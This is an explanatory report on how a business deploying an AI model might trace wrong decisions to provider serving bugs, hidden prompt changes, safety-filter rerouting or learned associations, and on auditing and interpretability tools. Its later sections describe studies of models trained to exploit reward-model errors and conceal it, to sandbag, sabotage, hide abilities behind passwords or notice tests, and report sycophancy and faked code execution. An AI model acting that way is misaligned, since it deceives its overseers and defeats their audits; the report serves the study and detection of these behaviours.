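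Outside engineers disagreed about how avoidable this was. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. His criticism seems fair for the ranking bug, since a test could have compared the fast routine's results with an exact ranking. But the bug appeared only in certain configurations, so a test run in just one configuration could easily have passed. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

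### What a customer could have seen

The insurer's own log would have shown the foreign characters straight away, provided it kept the raw output. The routing error would have been much harder to see. Suppose the assistant normally rejects 2% of valid claims, and the wrong servers raised this to 12%. The overall rate would then have been:

| Share of requests misrouted | Wrong rejections overall | Reviewed claims needed to notice |
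|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | |
| 0.8% | 2.08% | about 490,000 before and after |
| 16% | 3.60% | about 1,700 before and after |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of noticing the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 16% peak lasted an hour, so few insurers could have collected enough claims even then. For most of August, effectively no single customer could have detected the error, even with the statistical tests for model changes.

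Customers learned about the faults in stages. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice of serving bugs that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates of the corrupted output on those models. On 9 September, Anthropic reported two more bugs on its incident page, listing the models and dates but not explaining the mechanism. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. An insurer with good timestamps could have checked whether its wrong rejections fell within those dates. But it couldn't have identified the misrouted claims, because Anthropic described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests only as "a small percentage" and responses didn't show which server had produced them.

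The insurer would have learned more by sending the same claims to the same version of the model through both Anthropic and Amazon. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither cloud. If wrong rejections were clearly more common through Anthropic, a bad association in the weights could not explain the difference, although a difference in default settings might. This test needs only two accounts and many repeated requests.

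With a copy of the weights, the insurer could have rerun the failed claims on its own machines, got correct results and concluded that the weights were sound. It still wouldn't have found the cause, which was in Anthropic's routing rules, server configuration and compiled code.

### Changes to hidden instructions and to the model

A provider can also cause a failure by changing the instructions that it adds to every request. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to the company statement that VentureBeat reprints, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit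 had bypassed the company's review process.

*xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident in February, when an xAI engineering lead blamed an employee for telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Both edits came to light because users noticed strange answers. An instruction with less obvious effects, such as one to treat handwritten documents with caution, could have remained for months, and from outside its effects would have looked exactly like those of a bad association learned in training.

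After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's prompts with a record of changes. This makes diagnosis much easier, because an engineer can compare the date of an edit with the date of a failure, or run a model with and without the new sentence. These checks work only if the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't settle every case. When Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll soon afterwards, xAI did not clarify whether the edit of 14 May was responsible (The Decoder, 2025).

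OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is different, because the weights did change. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and the model became *sycophantic*, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

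The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Restoring the old version confirmed that the update was at fault but did not show which part of it. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, it tentatively suggested that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even an outsider with both versions of the weights could have measured only the difference in behaviour, because the evidence about the rewards was in OpenAI's training records.

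### Waiting for an explanation in 2026

Customers still depended on providers' explanations in 2026. On 12 February, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that the responses came from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, according to the thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

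The likely cause was a safety filter. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that when OpenAI's automated classifiers suspect cyber misuse, they can divert a request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that area. After repeated flags, they can divert every request from the account. Codex displays a notice, and the model field in the response changes. The subscriber used that field to locate the fault in minutes, but couldn't tell from it which request had triggered the filter. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme for verified security users, yet the subscriber reported that requests were diverted again even after verification.

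For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added checks on some requests that can delay an answer or block it. OpenAI says a high volume of suspicious requests can temporarily extend these checks to everything the account sends to two of the models. An insurer that covers cyberattacks could trigger the extended checks just by processing its claims. Ransomware claims processed on Monday might then slow down motor claims on Tuesday, and nothing in the motor claims would explain the delay.

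A provider's own records sometimes make a customer doubt which model handled their requests. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a customer had configured GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's usage page attributed most of a month's 8,558 turns to GPT-5.4. The customer asked whether OpenAI had rerouted the requests or the page was wrong. Each explanation calls for a different response, and only OpenAI could tell which was true.

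An incident notice may give businesses even less information. In the first update to *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026), OpenAI listed three affected API services and promised more information when it had it, but described no symptom that a customer could look for in a log. The provider also decides when its explanation is complete. Anthropic told Fortune in April that it had documented the causes of Claude Code's problems "in full", but those causes only partly explain the decline in one heavy user's logs.

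### The records that would help

Most of the missing evidence consists of short labels that a provider could attach to each request. Customers already get some of them.

| Record | What it would settle | What customers have received |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether an update caused the failure | A name in the response, which they can't verify |
| Serving configuration | Whether new software or arithmetic did | Anthropic's explanation after the 2025 faults |
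| Hardware route | Whether failures cluster on some machines | Anthropic's percentages for each platform, but nothing for each request |
| Effective settings | Whether a default changed | Several values in each OpenAI response |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the provider's text altered the answer | Chatbot prompts from xAI and Anthropic |
| Safety-filter actions | Whether a filter blocked or diverted the request | Refusal labels, notices, or a changed model name |
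| Change notices | What changed on the day failures began | Incident pages and release notes |
| Lookup by request identifier | Which of these applied to one failed request | A support process at OpenAI |

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few large companies that published their models' hidden instructions, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Providers had also said little about changes to their models. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to list their known limitations, but it did not mention the API that an insurer would use.

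Letting customers look up a request by its identifier would probably help most, because it would connect a customer's failures with the provider's records. OpenAI asks customers who dispute a safety block to send the request identifier, the time, the model, the exact message and a redacted description of the task. This process covers only safety blocks, and the customer has to rely on support staff for the answer.

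A broader service could have exposed the routing error quickly. The insurer could have sent Anthropic the request identifiers for 40 wrong rejections and 40 correct decisions from the worst hour, and received a server-group label for each. With the same invented rates, about 21 of the wrong rejections would have come from the wrong servers, compared with about 6 of the correct decisions. That difference would have been obvious, and it would have shown the insurer where to look. Without the labels, the insurer would have needed about 3,400 reviewed claims to notice the higher rejection rate.

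Labels such as "group A" and "group B" would be enough for this comparison, and the provider could keep the names of its chips and the design of its network secret. Details about safety filters are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to learn which wording gets through. A provider could still confirm that a filter had acted without revealing the rule behind it. An insurer could ask for the labels and this confirmation in its contract, where the law doesn't already require them.

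### What a pinned version leaves free to change

*Version pinning* means requesting a dated version of a model instead of an alias. It protects the insurer from a scheduled update and makes tests from different months easier to compare. Without it, even the provider's own scores can shift. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it keeps revising its models, so the scores it reports for older models come from recent versions of them and may differ from those it published earlier.

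Pinning a model version normally fixes its weights, but the provider can still change the servers, the number formats, the safety filters and any default that the customer hasn't set. Pinning Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would not have protected customers from the routing error. Providers have good reasons to keep changing the serving software. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes the models' lower costs partly to optimisations in how the company runs them, and customers benefit from the lower prices.

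Changes outside the weights can have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on a set of puzzle games under two harnesses. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on *compaction*, which condenses a long history to make room for more. These two settings tripled the score. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. If a provider changed a default of this kind, the pinned model name in the insurer's log would stay the same.

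Pinning a model doesn't guarantee that the provider will serve it, either. The Codex subscriber had selected GPT-5.3-Codex and received GPT-5.2. The insurer's harness should compare the requested and returned model names on every call and raise an alert if they differ unexpectedly.

Pinned model versions also expire. GitHub (2026) promised business customers of its Copilot coding tool that GPT-5.3-Codex would remain available for a year, until 4 February 2027, so that they could complete their security and safety reviews. A year is long by industry standards, but a policyholder could dispute a rejected claim after more than a year, when the insurer might no longer be able to rerun the claim on the model that rejected it.

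Moving to a new version takes work as well. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. An insurer in the middle of an investigation would therefore want to keep access to the old version after the new one arrives, so that it can run the same claims through both.

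### Investigating what the provider has deleted

Some business customers buy *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after responding. An insurer might want this because the provider can't leak text it no longer has. But if the insurer reports three weeks later that the model wrongly rejected a claim, the provider has no copy of the claim to examine. Anthropic's engineers faced a milder version of this problem in 2025, when they were not free to read some conversations that still existed.

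Old records can matter long after anyone expected to need them. In August 2026, Anthropic identified a security incident from the previous January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It could do this because it still had the transcripts, which its first search had missed. Most of these transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training, where privacy is less of an obstacle than it is with insurance claims.

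Providers can learn something from customers' conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic's tool Anthropic Insights groups conversations by topic and reports only descriptions and counts. Such a tool might show that complaints about garbled text had doubled in a week. It wouldn't let an engineer rerun the claim that failed, and it can't count conversations that the provider never stored.

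The conflict is smaller if the two companies keep different parts of the record. The insurer already has the full text of each claim in its interaction log. The provider could keep only the request identifier, the model version, the server group, the effective settings and any filter action, none of which needs to include a customer's name or medical history. When a claim fails, the insurer would send the identifier and, if the provider has to rerun the request, a copy of the text with consistent pseudonyms. Contracts would have to state that "zero" retention applies to the content but not to these operating records, and specify how long the provider keeps them. Appeals can arrive months after a rejection, so thirty days would often be too short.

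The provider would also need to save every version of its hidden instructions and be able to restore the old server configuration. Otherwise, a rerun could produce the right answer simply because the fault had gone.

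## Activations

If the provider's records show healthy servers, unchanged settings and the same version throughout, the insurer will mainly suspect a bad association that the model learned in training. Such an association has to act through the model's activations. The toy claims model had only two, 1.0 and 0.5. A real model has dozens of successive stages, or *layers*, and can compute thousands of activations per token in each layer. Nobody can interpret these numbers just by looking at them, so researchers have built tools that classify them, break them down, put them into words or change them.

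### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that an investigator trains on activations. To look for handwriting, the insurer's engineers would need activations from, say, 500 claims with handwritten receipts and 500 with typed ones. Training finds weights that make this sum high for one group and low for the other:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here each h is an activation. With invented weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the toy activations give a score of 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the receipt as handwritten. This shows that information about handwriting is present in the model, but not that it affected the decision. A probe can also detect something that accompanied handwriting in the 1,000 examples, such as a certain type of claim, rather than handwriting itself.

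A probe works only for a property that someone already suspects. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits activations into a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at any one token:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern at this token, which is usually zero. A person or another model names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. For a rejected claim, the output might list "handwritten document", "insurance fraud" and "date in the past". The names are interpretations, and the set of features can have unpredictable gaps, so handwriting could have affected the decision even if "handwritten document" is not on the list.

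*Attribution* estimates how much each feature, or each part of the input, contributed to an answer. In the last step of the toy model, these contributions can be calculated exactly. The score for `lookup_order` exceeds the score for `deny_request` by 3.5. The first activation contributes 1.0 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 3.0 of this and the second contributes 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.0) = 0.5. Earlier layers don't combine so simply, so the method uses a *gradient* there. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an activation changes slightly, and it can poorly predict the effect of a large change. An *attribution graph* links many such estimates to show which features influenced each other in producing the answer.

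Two newer tools describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples and tested them on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier tool that used the models' internals.

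An oracle may also make up an answer that suits the question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts.

A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the pair by the share of variation it recovers:

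FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

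To test whether something in the activations causes an answer, an investigator can change it and let the model continue, which is known as *steering*:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Δ is the direction of the change, such as from "handwritten" towards "typed", and α sets its strength relative to the size of the original activations. If the assistant then pays the claim, handwriting probably mattered. But a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the investigator should also try pushes of the same size in random directions. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards "mouse" when it was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

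### The planted objective of 2025

The best-known test of these tools is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. Researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams who did not know it to investigate. The objective was to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training. The model first learned of 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why.

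*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' evidence included features from a sparse autoencoder. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents.

The sparse autoencoder also depended on those documents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later repeated the investigation with AI agents in place of people. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way to search the training data.

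Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of evidence. They trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the natural-language autoencoder and ordinary conversation, the agent could find the root cause without any training data. For example, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of the activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

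This is the strongest result in favour of activations, but a provider would have some difficulty repeating it. The describing model started as a copy of the faulty one, so its weights already contained some information about the invented documents. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An agent that could search only the early training data, where the documents were, often found them almost immediately. An agent with all the training data did worse because it looked mainly in the data from later stages.

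In the insurer's case, searching the right part of the provider's training records might therefore identify a bad association faster than any study of activations.

### How much careful questioning can find

AuditBench compares investigators with and without internal tools on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours and not admit it. The behaviours include flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

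| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that have the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |

Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Other internal tools did better, but their value depended on how the model had been trained. On the models easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had milder training against confessing. After stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

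Part of the problem was that the agent failed to interpret the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even by 2025 standards, and a more capable one might have investigated those features.

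The best methods in the table require control over the raw text that reaches the model, which a chat API may not allow, so the insurer may not be able to use them. But ordinary conversations can also reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

People have had trouble with internal tools too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models another team had trained to underperform on tests, but could not do so reliably. The team's deception probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team struggled to tell which readings to trust. The audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an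 overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) was more successful. A person working with an AI agent identified three sabotaging models and cleared two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, so the result is weak evidence that catching them required looking inside them.

### Finding a hidden decision rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the insurer's problem. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigating program received ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

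| What the program had besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| An attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanation was true, asking the model worked best. Otherwise, the best attribution method helped by about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder's output did no better than chance at distinguishing the fields in the rule from the other fields. For the insurer, a "handwriting" feature might be active on every claim with a handwritten receipt, whether or not handwriting affected the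 decision.

Attribution identified the relevant fields better than these percentages suggest. For models that gave no explanation, the score was 78.4 with attribution and 61.6 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. Much of that advantage disappeared in the predictions because the program also had to work out exact thresholds, such as a risk score above 70. An engineer who only wants to know whether handwriting affects the model's output wouldn't need a threshold.

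An insurer, however, would start with far more than ten decisions. In Pando, attribution's advantage was about ten points when the program received only three decisions, and it shrank as the number grew. The program also could not choose its examples, whereas the insurer's engineers can take a rejected claim, change only the receipt and resend it. Attribution would therefore probably add less for them.

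### From planted faults to accidental ones

Nearly all of these tests use faults that researchers planted through extra training, which may itself make the faults easier to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to give small models the same behaviours, such as favouring Italian food whenever a conversation turned to food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. If the tools measured only the strength of the behaviour, the training method should have made little difference to the results.

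How the models learned the habit made a large difference. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average in directly trained models, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's ordinary answers. The figure was 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues worked the habit into a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how an accidental fault arises. The models were very small, with about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial model.

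The best results also generally required comparing the model with a similar one that lacked the habit. The provider could use the previous version if the insurer's fault came from an update, but there may be no clean version if the association was in the model from the start.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on faults that nobody had planted. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out surprising behaviour and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, a model from Google misread the function `randomNum(max, min)`, treating `max` as the upper limit although the code added `min` to the result. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, which showed that the misleading names had caused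 it.

Karvonen and colleagues had a large set of edits with known effects. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour, first from the transcript alone and then with an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when they used other AI models as predictors, allowed more tool calls or improved the prompts.

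Their explanation is that a planted fault tends to show up in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. An accidental fault is usually a response to something in the prompt, such as a parameter name or a handwritten receipt. The tools show the receipt and the denial, which the investigator could already see, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

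The test did not allow steering, because that would have come close to running the edit itself. It also covered only faults that a prompt edit can explain, and only behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of answers. A wrong rejection that happens once in fifty attempts would fall below that threshold. The result still matters for deployers, because the edits that supplied the right answers require no access to activations. An insurer could begin with this kind of investigation. Each one cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

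### Accidental faults in Claude

Anthropic has used activations to investigate accidental faults in its own models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples.

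In another case, Anthropic rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that activations were needed to come up with these explanations. They described each fault to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, asked for five possible causes, and repeated this ten times.

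| Fault in Claude Opus 4.6 | Cause that Anthropic reported | Cause among first three guesses, Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in Russian | Translated prompts with untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored the tool's result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Kept repeating a wrong answer after working out the right one | Had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

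This objection is fair against using activations as a source of ideas, but weaker against using them to choose between ideas. For the Russian reply, Opus 4.5 put the right cause first in only three of ten attempts, and an engineer with five plausible causes still has to decide which to check. The training data confirmed the cause of the Russian reply, but an outsider could not have searched that data even with a correct guess.

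Activations may be more useful for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations during 16 evaluations. They found signs in more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. If a claims assistant behaved differently on the insurer's saved test claims than on live ones, the engineers could wrongly conclude that a repair had worked. The measure is rough, and it also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

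### Reaching activations without the weights

Whoever runs a model can compute its activations and send an outsider the results without handing over the weights. The tools differ in what they would require from the provider:

| Tool | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| Probe | Return activations for labelled claims, or train and run the probe itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | Return the names and strengths of active features |
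| Attribution | Calculate gradients for a chosen answer |
| Oracle or natural-language autoencoder | Run a reading model that it has trained for this purpose |
| Steering | Change activations partway through a request and return the new answer |

The insurer could train a probe with raw activations alone. To build an oracle or a natural-language autoencoder of the kinds described here, it would also need the model under study, because both start as copies of it.

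Such remote services exist for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for studying how AI models work internally, lets visitors run natural-language autoencoders on several of them. An insurer could run its claims through these to see what the descriptions look like. But the results would be weak evidence about Claude or GPT, since a different model may not have learned anything odd about handwriting.

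Providers have reasons not to return raw activations. From logits alone, an attacker can recover only a scrambled version of the last layer's weights, but with the matching activations as well, the attacker could work out those weights exactly. Activations can also reveal the text the model has read. Activation oracles are trained partly on questions about a model's hidden instructions, and natural-language autoencoders sometimes quote the input word for word. A customer with the right tools might therefore be able to read instructions that the provider added to the request. For the same reason, activations from a medical claim need as much protection as the claim itself.

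An interface that returned only named features would reveal less. It could show that "document forgery" was active at the decision token without returning any raw numbers. But the insurer would have to rely on the provider's names for the features, and would not know which concepts the provider had left out.

Under the narrowest option, the provider would run the test. The insurer could send 40 wrongly rejected claims, each in a handwritten and a typed version, without saying which was which. The provider would return a probe score for each version, along with the denial rates after steering the model in the suspected direction and in random directions. The insurer could use typed claims from other files, with known answers, to check that the probe worked. Describing activations in words would be practical if the provider limited this to the relevant tokens. A natural-language autoencoder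 produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing ten activations from each of the 80 versions would take about 400,000 tokens.

The provider would also have to reproduce the conditions under which the customer's requests ran. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API. A fault that the insurer sees through the API might not occur on a research server.

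Letting the insurer send its own code would be more flexible but harder to secure. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a tool that runs an auditor's code while blocking access to the weights. The paper calls this tool a guard, not a security boundary, so a provider would need something stronger to protect a commercial model.

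In late 2026, an ordinary customer probably could not get any of this from a leading provider. Most of these providers' leading models no longer returned even logprobs, which reveal much less. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators did the work on Claude's activations described here. They have had oracles for at least one Claude model since 2025, so Anthropic could in principle run such tests for customers.

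The insurer would gain most from such a service after exhausting its own experiments. Resending claims with typed receipts would not show which other harmless details lead to rejections. The provider could steer against the suspected direction across thousands of past claims and report which other rejections turned into payments. If many of those claims had a rubber stamp or a foreign address instead of handwriting, the engineers would know what to test next. No published experiment described here has tried this on a deployer's real failures. In Pando, the sparse autoencoder's features did not reveal which fields affected the decision, so the insurer should confirm any finding by editing the claims and running them again.

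## Fine-tuning access and full weights

Suppose the insurer's experiments have shown that a handwritten receipt makes the assistant more likely to reject a valid claim. The engineers still don't know whether the model can judge such claims properly, and typing up every receipt is a clumsy fix. Fine-tuning can help with both problems because it changes the weights, and a provider can offer it without sharing them. The customer uploads claims with the correct decisions, and the provider trains a private copy of the model and runs it for them.

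### A short training run as a test

If 20 corrected claims are enough to stop the wrong rejections, the model could probably already judge these claims but wasn't using the ability. Twenty examples contain too little information to teach a model how insurance works. Researchers call this kind of training *eliciting* an ability, as opposed to *teaching* a new one.

Before training, a model with an unused ability and a model without it can give the same wrong answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much the model absorbs from its training examples. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its *loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. They add up the losses and subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

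EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × L

L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and the result, in bits, is the *excess description length*. With invented losses for 200 corrected claims:

| | First loss | Later losses | L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 3.0 | 0.6, then 0.2 each time | 0.2 | 3.2 bits |
| Ability learned from the examples | 3.0 | Fall slowly, so that all 200 average 1.7 | 0.2 | 300 bits |

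In the first row, the losses add up to 3.0 + 0.6 + (198 × 0.2) = 43.2, and subtracting 200 × 0.2 leaves 3.2. The two models perform equally well at the start and at the end, but one needed about a hundred times more information to make the same improvement.

Experiments suggest that elicitation can require very little data or very few trained parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to their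 online summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering the activations was ineffective.

A quick improvement can also have more mundane causes. Donoway and colleagues warn that early examples may teach only the format of the answer. If the harness had been misreading the assistant's form, 20 examples might correct the form without improving the model's judgement. The training might also make the model approve every claim, so the test set should include handwritten claims that deserve a denial. And the private copy may run on different machines from the original, so a serving fault could disappear by coincidence. To check for this, the engineers could fine-tune another copy on claims that the model already decides correctly. If that copy also stops rejecting handwritten claims, the corrections were not the reason.

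A failed run is even harder to interpret. *Confirmation bias* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how two top performers had researched their answers, but this worked no better than asking GPT-4o directly. The model may have lacked the ability, or the examples may have been too few or of the wrong kind.

### Training the model towards the fault

Fine-tuning can also reveal a fault that ordinary questions miss. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected fault and measure how readily it learns the fault. A model that already has the fault in some situations should need less training to show it in all of them.

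The method depends on restricting the training. In most of the experiments, Kane and colleagues run 100 training steps but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. They then divide the amount of bad behaviour this produces by the amount produced when all the trainable parameters are updated. They repeat this with a model that lacks the fault, or with unrelated kinds of bad behaviour. The comparison fails if p is so small that the model learns nothing, or so large that every model learns the fault.

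They first tried this on five small models they had trained to misbehave only when the instructions implied nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting tricks brought out the bad behaviour about equally often in these models and in harmless counterparts. After training with 5% of the parameters, every faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its counterpart did.

They also tested a fault nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes pretends to have run code, although it took a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the model reached 64% of its fully trained level for pretending to run code, and 0% for the other two behaviours.

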